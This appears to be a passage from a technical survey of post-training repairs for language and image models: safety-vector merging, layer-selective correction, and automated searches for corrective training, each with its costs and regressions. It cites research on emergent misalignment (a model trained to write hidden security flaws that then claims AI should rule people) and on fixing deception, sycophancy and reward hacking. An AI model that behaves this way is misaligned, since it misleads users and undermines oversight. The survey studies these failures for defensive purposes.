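Here θ_tuned is the fine-tuned model, θ_safe is the chat model it started from, and θ_unsafe is a less safe counterpart. The difference in brackets is the safety vector, and γ controls how much of it to add. Bhardwaj and colleagues make θ_unsafe by training a copy of the chat model to be less safe. If θ_unsafe were the model from before safety training, the difference would also include changes in helpfulness, because that stage usually makes a model more helpful as well as safer.

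If fine-tuning has moved the model by −λ times the safety vector, adding γ times the vector leaves −(λ − γ) times it. The repair is exact when γ = λ. Nobody knows λ in advance, and the safety vector may also contain changes unrelated to safety. Suppose one weight controls refusals and another controls a task skill:

| Model or vector | Refusal weight | Task weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safe chat model | 1.0 | 0 |
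| Less safe copy | 0 | 0.4 |
| Safety vector | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Repaired, γ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Repaired, γ = 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Setting γ = 0.5 returns the refusal weight to its original value but undoes a fifth of the task learning. Setting γ = 1 undoes two fifths and pushes the refusal weight past its original value, which could make the model refuse harmless requests.

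Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets, covering general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming, and mathematics. These are the average shares of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4:

| Fine-tuning and test questions | Original | Fine-tuned | With RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, their 550 questions | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% |
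| LoRA, three other collections | 1.5% | 18.6% | 6.2% |
| All weights, their 550 questions | 2.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| All weights, three other collections | 1.5% | 9.2% | 1.6% |

The other collections are the fairer test, because Bhardwaj and colleagues made the less safe copy using questions from their own set. Task scores fell by an average of 0.8 points for LoRA and by about 0.1 for full fine-tuning. The repair carried over only partly to other languages. On Chinese and Vietnamese translations of the 550 questions, the repaired models still gave harmful answers 24% to 38% of the time, compared with 15% and 10% for the original model.

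### Correcting selected layers

In later comparisons, RESTA lost much more of the task learning. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, try to avoid this by changing only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have affected safety:

1. Train a second adapter on 100 to 2,500 public examples of harmful requests with safe answers. One such adapter serves for every task.
2. For each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's to get V, and calculate C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. Compare the task adapter's change ΔW with its projection CΔW, using the cosine similarity ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW).
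3. Where ρ is below a threshold, usually 0.6 to 0.8, replace ΔW with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_s, where ΔW_s is the safe adapter's change. Leave the other layers alone.

The similarity test has two weaknesses. V is the difference between a chat model and its base, so it contains the mixture of safety and helpfulness that Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted to avoid. The formula also ignores sign. If V is (1, 0), a change of (−1, 0) directly opposes it, but the projection is also (−1, 0), so ρ is 1, the same as for a change in the safe direction. The test therefore detects only changes at a wide angle to the line through V, although Djuhera and colleagues say that it detects changes opposed to safety.

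The method still did well in the paper's experiments. The table compares it with RESTA, SafeLoRA (which projects adapter changes onto the same kind of safety subspace), and adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data. "Harmful" is the share of answers that a safety classifier flagged on DirectHarm, a collection of harmful requests. The tasks are school mathematics (GSM8K) and biomedical questions (PubMedQA).

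| Model and task | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeLoRA | Safety data in training | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, PubMedQA | Accuracy | 55.2% | 72.6% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| | Harmful | 5.0% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 10.7% | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, GSM8K | Accuracy | 73.8% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| | Harmful | 11.3% | 28.3% | 11.9% | 15.1% | 12.5% | 8.8% |
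| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | Accuracy | 54.6% | 77.0% | 56.3% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| | Harmful | 14.2% | 22.1% | 18.3% | 19.4% | 12.5% | 10.1% |

RESTA removed about nine-tenths of the task gain in all three cases, as if it had mostly reversed the fine-tuning. SafeMERGE kept almost all of the gain. How the layers are chosen seems to matter. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers of the Llama-3.1 model by the size of the difference instead of its angle, accuracy fell to 42.1% and the harmful share was 17.4%.

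### Keeping the main directions of the safety vector

Another approach is to remove the unwanted part of the safety vector before adding it. In the two-weight example, that means adding (1, 0) instead of (1, −0.4), so that γ = 0.5 restores the refusal weight and leaves the task weight at 1.0. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, look for the useful part with a low-rank projection. They run 128 harmful requests, with refusals as answers, through the safe model and record the outputs of each linear layer. A singular value decomposition then gives the directions in which those outputs vary most. If the columns of U are the first r directions, the repair is

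θ_repaired = θ_tuned + αUUᵀ(θ_safe − θ_unsafe)

The number of directions LSSF keeps differs between layers. Each direction accounts for a share pᵢ of the total variation and contributes −pᵢ ln pᵢ to an entropy. LSSF keeps directions until their combined contributions exceed a set fraction of the total entropy. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the contributions are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. The first direction contributes 31% of the total and the first two contribute 71%, so a 70% threshold would keep two. LSSF can also give the leading directions extra weight.

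Zhou and colleagues' proof assumes that the part of the safety vector that harms other abilities will not appear among the main directions, but outputs may vary a lot in a direction that has nothing to do with safety. One of their experiments supports the assumption better. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on safety examples, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87% to 98%. But its score on hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.3% to 20.0%, and its instruction-following score fell from 81.7% to 35.0%. Adding only the main directions of the same change to the original model also gave 98% refusals, with scores of 68.5% on reasoning and 81.9% on instruction following.

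Their main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the results for the Llama model after LoRA fine-tuning to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics:

| Treatment | Task accuracy | Refusals: AdvBench | Refusals: HarmfulQA | Refusals: CatQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 63% | 4% | 49% | 12% |
| Safety data in training | 64% | 87% | 51% | 15% |
| RESTA | 25% | 33% | 86% | 62% |
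| LSSF | 64% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The fine-tuning data seem to have included some harmful examples, so the first row probably overstates the effect of harmless data. Zhou and colleagues also ran RESTA with γ = 1, twice the strength Bhardwaj and colleagues used, which may explain part of the loss in accuracy. On Qwen2.5, the same setting lowered accuracy only from 68% to 63%. LSSF left Qwen2.5's accuracy at 68% and raised its AdvBench refusals from 20% to 100%.

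The projection did reduce performance when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of the Llama model on medical questions. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.44 to 0.42 with LSSF and to 0.18 with RESTA.

### Translating adapter weights

RESTA and LSSF each calculate one safety vector and use it for every task. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, argue that different adapters need different corrections, and train a network to produce them. Their method, NeWTral, starts from pairs of adapters in eight fields, such as medicine, law and chemistry. One adapter in each pair learned from field data alone, and the other from the same data plus safety examples. The network learns to turn the weights of the first into those of the second. It can then correct a new adapter without any training data.

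The method actually combines two translators. One makes small changes and preserves most of the adapter's knowledge, while the other makes large changes and produces more refusals. For each matrix, a third network, the router, calculates a number g between 0 and 1 from statistics such as the mean and variance of the weights. The corrected matrix is

W_corrected = (1 − g)W_cautious + gW_aggressive

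The router's training loss gives equal weight to staying near the cautious output and reaching the safe adapter. If the safe adapter lies 60% of the way from the cautious output to the aggressive one, the best g is therefore 0.3.

Arazzi and colleagues tested seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The average share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from about 70% to 13%, compared with 1.4% for adapters trained with safety data. Accuracy on questions in the adapters' own fields fell by 3.7 points on average, against 2.8 for the safety-trained adapters. Accuracy fell by 23 points with the aggressive translator alone. That translator maps adapters from different fields to nearly the same weights, which removes much of what made them different.

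The seven models were base models that had never learned to refuse, so NeWTral was adding safety behaviour here rather than restoring it. It was also much less effective on 14 adapters that Arazzi and colleagues downloaded from a public site, where the share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve of these adapters improved, and two became more harmful, by 4 and 6 points. Five of the 14 were made for chat models but were tested on base models. Of the 1,000 answers, 207 changed from harmful to safe and 61 changed from safe to harmful.

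The argument for correcting each adapter separately is that safety data changed the weights differently in different fields. The average cosine similarity between these changes was only 0.028, where 0 means unrelated. But separately trained adapters also differ for random reasons, and random differences in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. These differences could hide a small shared part that still has a large effect on refusals. Bhardwaj and colleagues reduced harmful answers across five kinds of fine-tuning with one vector, which is consistent with a shared part.

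### When merging weakens safety

Merging weights can also cause the problem that these methods are meant to solve. Developers often average several specialised models to combine their skills, and Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, report what this did to the toxicity of Llama-3 8B:

| Model | Toxic answers | Reasoning score |
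|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned base | 18.4% | 73.5 |
| Safety-trained model | 6.1% | 69.2 |
| First specialist | 25.8% | 79.1 |
| Second specialist | 24.1% | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7% | 78.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8% | 77.4 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 79.6 |

The plain average was more toxic than the base, even though the mix contained a safety-trained model. Its toxicity rate was also well above 18.6%, the mean of the four rates, so the safety model had less influence than its share of the mix would suggest. Roy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues in which a single misaligned model could dominate the safety behaviour of a merged model.

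AlignMerge, their own method, chooses the merged model's change δ from the aligned base by minimising

Σₖ λₖ‖δ − Δₖ‖² + λ_align‖Pδ‖² + λ_bud max(0, A_min − A)²

where Δₖ is the change that model k made to the base. The first term keeps the merged model close to the specialists. The second penalises movement in the directions P to which safety behaviour is most sensitive, and the third applies only if an alignment score A falls below a minimum. The distances in the first two terms give more weight to directions that affect the model's predictions strongly.

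In the two-weight example, fine-tuning lowered the refusal weight by 0.5 and raised the task weight by 1. If the method penalises changes to the refusal weight with a coefficient of 4, it chooses the change δ₁ that minimises (δ₁ + 0.5)² + 4δ₁², which gives δ₁ = −0.1. The refusal weight then falls by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the task weight still rises by 1.

### Repair afterwards or safety data during training

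In the 2025 comparison by Djuhera and colleagues, SafeLoRA, a projection applied after fine-tuning, usually left models less safe than adding safety examples during fine-tuning did. SafeLoRA models gave a higher share of harmful answers in seven of eight combinations of model and task on DirectHarm, and in five of eight on a second set of requests. Timing does not fully explain this, because SafeMERGE is also applied after fine-tuning and was at least as safe as adding safety examples during training in all eight combinations on DirectHarm. SafeMERGE uses an adapter trained on safety examples, whereas SafeLoRA uses only the difference between two existing models. Access to safety examples may matter more than when the developer uses them.

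Arazzi and colleagues compared more methods and averaged the results over eight fields. Two of the late repairs started from chat models, which were already less harmful.

| Method | When applied | Harmful requests that succeeded: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data in training | During training | 71.4% | 2.0% |
| Safety term in the loss | During training | 71.4% | 6.0% |
| Penalty for drifting from the base | During training | 71.4% | 71.2% |
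| SafeLoRA | Afterwards | 71.4% | 53.7% |
| SPLoRA | Afterwards | 54.1% | 46.8% |
| CSULoRA | Afterwards | 54.1% | 43.6% |
| NeWTral | Afterwards | 71.4% | 10.5% |

For the training methods, "before" means an adapter trained without them. Penalising drift from the base model had no effect because the base model had no refusals to preserve. Including safety data in training worked far better than the other methods here, but it did poorly in the LSSF experiment, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to harmful examples in the fine-tuning set. A developer who controls the data and can check it should therefore add safety examples from the start. For a finished adapter of unknown origin, repair after training may be the only option.

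### Short corrective fine-tuning

A developer who has the model and some good examples can also train it a little further. Evidence for this comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, including statements that AI should rule over people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests gave a legitimate reason for the flaws.

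Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning an emergently misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its alignment. They also found directions in the model's activations that corresponded to misaligned characters, one of which largely controlled the misalignment. This may be why so little data was needed. If narrow training mainly strengthens a character the model already had from pretraining, a few examples of ordinary behaviour could weaken it again.

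Corrective fine-tuning for refusals can harm a model's reasoning. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, training on safety examples alone cut the model's reasoning score by more than two-thirds. Mixing in task examples might prevent this, but it requires the task data. SafeMERGE is a compromise that does the corrective training in a separate adapter and applies the result only to some layers.

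### What the tests measure

Nearly all of this evidence comes from answers to fixed lists of openly harmful requests. A model with a low score refuses those requests, but the reason could be a general reluctance to cause harm or a narrow habit of refusing anything that resembles them. RESTA's weaker results in Chinese and Vietnamese suggest that some of the repair depends on the form of the request. NeWTral's results suggest something similar. Its repaired models failed in 28% and 33% of cases against two automated attacks that reworded or varied the prompts, more than twice as often as on plain requests.

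The figures also depend on how the answers are judged. For adapters trained with safety data on the smaller Qwen2.5 model, one classifier flagged 19.1% of the answers to harmful requests, a second flagged 1.4% of the same answers, and a keyword search found no refusal in 0.8% of them. A test with only harmful requests also can't show whether a model refuses too much, which is why the task scores matter.

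Emergent misalignment is harder to detect with refusal tests. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on flawed code still refused most harmful requests, so a refusal test would have missed most of what was wrong with it. The Alignment Quality Index, the score A in AlignMerge, is meant to detect deeper problems by measuring how clearly a model's activations separate safe from unsafe text. Roy and colleagues cite evidence that the index can fall while refusal rates stay the same. They report a score of 0.77 for AlignMerge and 0.59 for plain averaging, but AlignMerge optimises this index directly, so the improvement is weak evidence of a deeper change.

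Arazzi and colleagues measured how the repair shifted one model's activations along the direction most closely associated with refusal. Harmful requests moved by 36.7 units and harmless questions by 6.1, so the translator had not simply made the model refuse more of everything. This evidence covers only refusals. Testing whether the model behaves well when nobody asks it for anything harmful would require open-ended questions like those Betley and colleagues used, and testing whether a repair survives further fine-tuning would require a separate experiment.

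## Costs and side effects compared with fine-tuning and full retraining

A developer with a faulty model can usually choose between an offline fix and more training. The offline fix nearly always takes less computation, but labels and testing can cost more than the computation does. A change that raises the average score may also cause errors in cases the model used to handle correctly.

### Counting the computation

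Multiplying an input by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so running n inputs through a network with N weights takes about 2Nn operations. Training adds a backward pass, which computes gradients for the activations and for the weights. Each of these two sets of gradients takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so one training pass takes about 6Nn operations and E epochs take about 6NnE.

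Refitting the final layer needs only one forward pass, after which the stored features serve for the whole fit. On the same data, the cost relative to fine-tuning everything is

2Nn / 6NnE = 1/(3E)

Refitting the final layer on the Waterbirds training set would take about 1/300 as much computation as fine-tuning on it for 100 epochs. Refitting on the validation set, which is a quarter of the size, would take about 1/1,200 as much.

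The linear fit adds little computation beyond running the language model. For a model with 8 billion weights and 4,096 features, fitting a reward head takes about 16,000 operations per example in each pass, or 16 million over a thousand passes. Running the language model on a single token takes 16 billion.

In a language model, n counts tokens. Image networks reuse each weight at many positions, so these formulas underestimate their totals, but the ratio is about the same. The saving is smaller when the alternative is a short training run. Developers often fine-tune language models for only one to three epochs, which makes the fraction between 1/3 and 1/9. Storing features also rules out using a new random crop of each image in every epoch, as image training often does.

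Freezing most of the weights saves less computation if the trainable ones are near the input. To update the first layer, the backward pass has to compute activation gradients through every later layer, so each epoch takes about 4Nn operations, two-thirds of the amount needed to train every weight. The same applies to low-rank adapters (LoRA) in every layer. Adapters save more memory than computation. The Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, or 16 billion numbers for an 8-billion-weight model and 80 million for an adapter with 0.5% as many weights.

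### Labels, diagnosis and testing

Once the features are stored, AFR refits the last layer in less than a minute on standard hardware, according to Qiu and colleagues. Competing methods that train a second network can take hours, and one of them, Correct-N-Contrast, takes about ten times as long as standard training. But tuning these methods usually also requires group labels. At five seconds per image, labeling the backgrounds of the 1,199 validation images in Waterbirds would take a person about 100 minutes, far longer than refitting the layer.

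Someone also has to discover the fault and identify its likely cause before choosing a fix. This can take more effort than any other step, and it takes about as much for an offline fix as for full retraining with corrected data. A refitted final layer also needs the same tests as a retrained network, even if it took only a minute to fit, because it can change the model's answer to any input.

### Probing before fine-tuning

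Training more of the network can also give worse results. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes a pretrained encoder and fits only a new head. They measured accuracy on data like the training set and on data from a different source, such as sketches instead of photographs. These are the averages over ten datasets:

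| Method | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | about 86% | about 69% |

Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features only in the directions that occur in the training data. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and the network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the head. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to their ideal value of 1, and v starts at 0. In every training example, x₂ is 0.

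Linear probing raises v to 1, which gives the right answer for every input. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together and stops when their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Since no training example involves x₂, b₂ stays at 1, and the network computes x₁ + 0.79x₂. This fits the training data perfectly but underestimates the effect of x₂. Fine-tuning after linear probing changes nothing, because v is already 1.

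In real networks, fine-tuning after probing still changes the features, but Kumar and colleagues found that they moved 10 to 100 times less than under ordinary fine-tuning. The extra step takes one forward pass, or about 3% of a ten-epoch run. Stopping fine-tuning early did not work as well. But when the pretrained features were poor or the new data closely resembled the old, ordinary fine-tuning did better than probing on both the old and the new data.

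Unlike DFR, probing first does not reduce reliance on a spurious feature if the data for both steps contain the correlation.

### Choosing which layers to train

Surgical fine-tuning trains one block of layers and freezes the rest. If S is the set of layers to train, it solves

minimise over θᵢ for i in S: average loss on the new data

with all other weights fixed. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tried this with small labelled datasets from the new conditions. The best block depended on what had changed. For blurred or noisy images it was the first block, which beat full fine-tuning by almost 3 points on average on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. For familiar classes with new subtypes, such as different vegetables, a middle block was best. For spurious correlations, including Waterbirds and CelebA, it was the last layer.

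They also tested a larger network, CLIP ViT-B/16, on tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from different regions and years (FMoW).

| Layers trained | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer only | 90.1% | 36.9% |

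The hospitals' images differ in lighting, which may be why changing the first layer is enough. In the satellite images, buildings differ between regions in shape and spacing, which later layers represent. Refitting only the last layer helps little on these images, so DFR's success on Waterbirds does not extend to every kind of fault.

Part of the advantage comes from choosing the best of several blocks after seeing their results. Lee and colleagues also tested two automatic rules based on gradients, which could beat full fine-tuning but not the best manual choice. On the corrupted images, the advantage over full fine-tuning shrank with more new data, as one would expect if freezing layers mainly prevents overfitting.

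Low-rank adapters restrict training in a different way, by limiting the rank of the change to each weight matrix. Training few weights does not guarantee few side effects. When Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, LoRA weakened refusals more than fine-tuning all the weights did. This does not show that adapters are generally less safe, because the comparison covers one chat model, and the learning rate and length of training also affect how much a model changes.

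### Regressions behind a small gain

A regression is an input that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. If a change fixes F errors and causes R regressions among n test inputs, accuracy changes by

(F − R)/n

Average accuracy therefore shows only the difference between F and R. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports both F and R, measured on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, for several attempts to correct an 18-layer image network by retraining part of it.

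| Part retrained | Errors fixed | New errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of seven layer groups | 55 | 49 | +6 |
| A different three groups, second network | 62 | 40 | +22 |
| 30% of individual weights, second network | 42 | 59 | −17 |
| Three groups, network trained with Adam | 146 | 148 | −2 |

In the first row, accuracy rose from 95.48% to 95.54%. The model lost 0.5% of its previously correct answers and corrected 12% of its errors. In the last row, predictions for 294 images switched between right and wrong, but accuracy changed by only 0.02 percentage points.

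The first result is also too small to count as an improvement. By chance, F − R has a standard deviation of about √(F + R), which is 10 here, so a net gain of 6 could easily be due to chance. Pasichnyk had chosen the layers by measuring gradients on the network's errors in the same test images, which could also have inflated the gain.

In an earlier version of the paper, Pasichnyk claimed that these gradients identify the right layers to repair. He has since tested all 35 ways of choosing three of the seven groups and withdrawn the claim. The results ranged from 18 fewer errors to 20 more, and the original choice ranked 11th. The gradients did help identify layers to leave alone, since the worst combinations consisted mostly of layers with small gradients. The +22 in the second row fell to +9 when he repeated the correction in the full comparison.

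Full retraining causes regressions too. Pasichnyk trained a second network from scratch with a different momentum schedule. It correctly classified 172 images that the first network had got wrong, but misclassified at least 138 that the first had got right. The partial correction changed far fewer answers, which can matter to people who rely on the model and have learned where it fails.

To measure regressions, a developer has to run the old and new models on the same inputs and count F and R separately, overall and for each group. A few regressions on waterbirds on land would matter more than the same number on landbirds on land, because the waterbird group has so few images. With language models, the developer has to sample several answers to each prompt, because random sampling can turn a right answer into a wrong one even when the model hasn't changed. The tests also have to cover behaviour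 that the fix was not meant to change, since a correction can replace one fault with another, as in reward bias substitution.

### Whether a fix lasts

A small change after training leaves most of the network that produced the old behaviour in place, so a little more training may bring that behaviour back. If someone refits the head and then resumes standard training on the original unbalanced data, the loss again favours weights that fit the majority groups. Training the encoder further can also change the features so that the corrected head no longer suits them.

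Later fine-tuning can also weaken the effects of larger training efforts, as when even harmless fine-tuning weakened the refusals that Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned in extensive safety training. How well a correction survives therefore depends on its size, the later training data and whether anything in the new loss preserves the corrected behaviour.

A developer who controls later training can maintain a correction by keeping some corrective examples in the data or repeating the fix after every update. Repeating a last-layer refit requires one more forward pass over the held-out set. Neither option helps when other people fine-tune published weights. Evaluators should therefore test whether a correction lasts by training the corrected model on an unrelated task, then measuring the original fault and the regressions again.

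### Automated search for corrective training

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests short corrective training more broadly. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to reduce ten faults in language models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included sycophancy, deception, hallucination and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, writing training programs and sharing their results. Each program could train the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 graphics processor.

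The score for each program started from the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, so it is zero if any benchmark score does not improve. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

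Supervised fine-tuning was the main method in 56% of the 1,601 programs, and preference optimisation in 28%. Reinforcement learning was rare because of the time limit. In 63% of the programs, the agents added ordinary instruction data, a penalty on changes in output probabilities, or something similar to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Most training answers came from the target model. One program for deception trained a rank-8 adapter only in the attention layers, using 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

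To see whether the data or the training objective mattered more, Chen and colleagues repeated the search for sycophancy with some options removed.

| Permitted training | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, with self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Self-distillation trains the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. The best program overall first corrected the copy by moving its activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy. It then trained the model to imitate the corrected copy, which made the corrected behaviour part of the stored weights. These are single runs on one small model, and even the best program achieved only slightly more than a quarter of the possible improvement.

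For all ten faults, the top program also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected programs reduced nearly all the faults in audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the responses. Optimising for one benchmark was much less reliable. A program chosen by a single prompt-injection test achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that test, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others.

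An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour for ideas. A search with five agents for 48 hours costs up to $960, and training 150 programs takes another 75 hours of processor time. One human idea costs up to $1,200, for a maximum of eight hours' work. The best programs beat the best human ideas for all seven faults that people worked on, although the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

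### How the study checked for side effects

Chen and colleagues rejected any program that significantly lowered the model's score on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) or following precise instructions (IFEval). The ten selected programs largely preserved general knowledge, but all of them lowered the instruction-following score, five by 9.5 to 12 points. The program against reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

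These programs passed because the check rejected a model only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points to fail. Smaller test sets make this check easier to pass because the intervals are wider. Fein and colleagues used a stricter test for reward models, which requires enough evidence to rule out a loss of 5 points. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, says that the selected methods preserve general capability. The wording in the later version, "largely preserves", is closer to the evidence but still somewhat overstates how well the methods preserve instruction following.

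In two larger experiments, the agents worked on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, in models with 32 and 72 billion weights. Each experiment used 96 H100 processors for a week, or about 16,000 processor-hours. The checks also covered refusal of harmless requests, incoherent text, signs that the model detected it was being tested, and significant losses on any of the ten behaviours. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of 73 rejections for the smaller model and 84 of 90 for the larger. For the smaller model, the highest-scoring rejected version had a safety score of 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one. Without the refusal check, the search would have selected a less helpful model, and the reported improvement would have more than doubled.

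The closest comparison with a full training process used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some supervised alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally applies. In about 60 hours, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 found around 2,400 examples that brought the checkpoint's Petri score to 65%, against 72% for the released model. The comparison favours the agent's data because the agent selected it using the same kind of audit, and the audit covered only the ten target faults. The result therefore does not show that 2,400 examples could replace the normal training.

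Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their approach also depends on having good tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research can look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Fixed benchmarks reduce this risk for known faults but cannot reveal faults that nobody has thought to measure.

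### When full retraining is necessary

Full retraining is the main option when the network lacks the necessary features and a small dataset can't teach them. In the ImageNet shape test, training from scratch on stylised images raised shape bias far more than a new head did. Retraining is also the clearest remedy when a model must not have learned from certain data, because an offline fix can suppress the effects of that data without any proof that they are gone. Unless retraining changes the data or the objective, the same fault is likely to return.

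In the table, "full fine-tuning" means 6Nn operations per epoch, and the computation column leaves out labelling and testing.

| Fix | What it needs | Computation | What it can correct | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head on balanced data | Held-out examples with group labels | One forward pass and a linear fit | Too much weight on a known spurious feature | The encoder lacks the core feature or mixes it with the spurious one |
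| New head without group labels | Class labels, and usually some group labels for tuning | One forward pass and a linear fit | Reliance on a feature that few or no labels record | Mislabelled examples or the wrong group get the extra weight |
| Logit adjustment | Class shares in training and use | Almost none | Bias against rare classes | Reliance on spurious features remains |
| Correcting a reward model | Scored answers, or pairs that differ in the bias | One forward pass over the answers | A bias that is countable or lies along one direction | Later training exploits another bias |
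| Removing or reweighting components | A reliable way to find them | Forward passes, sometimes gradients | A fault concentrated in a few parts | Other abilities suffer |
| Choosing or averaging checkpoints | Saved versions and a test for the fault | Forward passes for testing | A bad stopping point or a bad update | Useful changes are lost, or the average performs badly |
| Adding a safety vector | Related models that differ in safety | Little, once those models exist | Refusals weakened by fine-tuning | Task learning is partly undone |
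| Probing, then fine-tuning | Labelled task data and good pretrained features | Slightly more than full fine-tuning | Poor accuracy on unfamiliar data | Spurious correlations in the data remain |
| Surgical fine-tuning | Labelled examples of the new conditions | About one-third to two-thirds of full fine-tuning | A fault confined to one stage of processing | Training the wrong layers |
| Low-rank adapter | Examples of the wanted behaviour | About two-thirds of full fine-tuning | A specific behaviour | Refusals or instruction following get worse |
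| Full retraining | Corrected data or a new objective | Every epoch again, and pretraining if the base is at fault | Missing features, or data the model should not have used | High cost, new regressions, or the same fault again |
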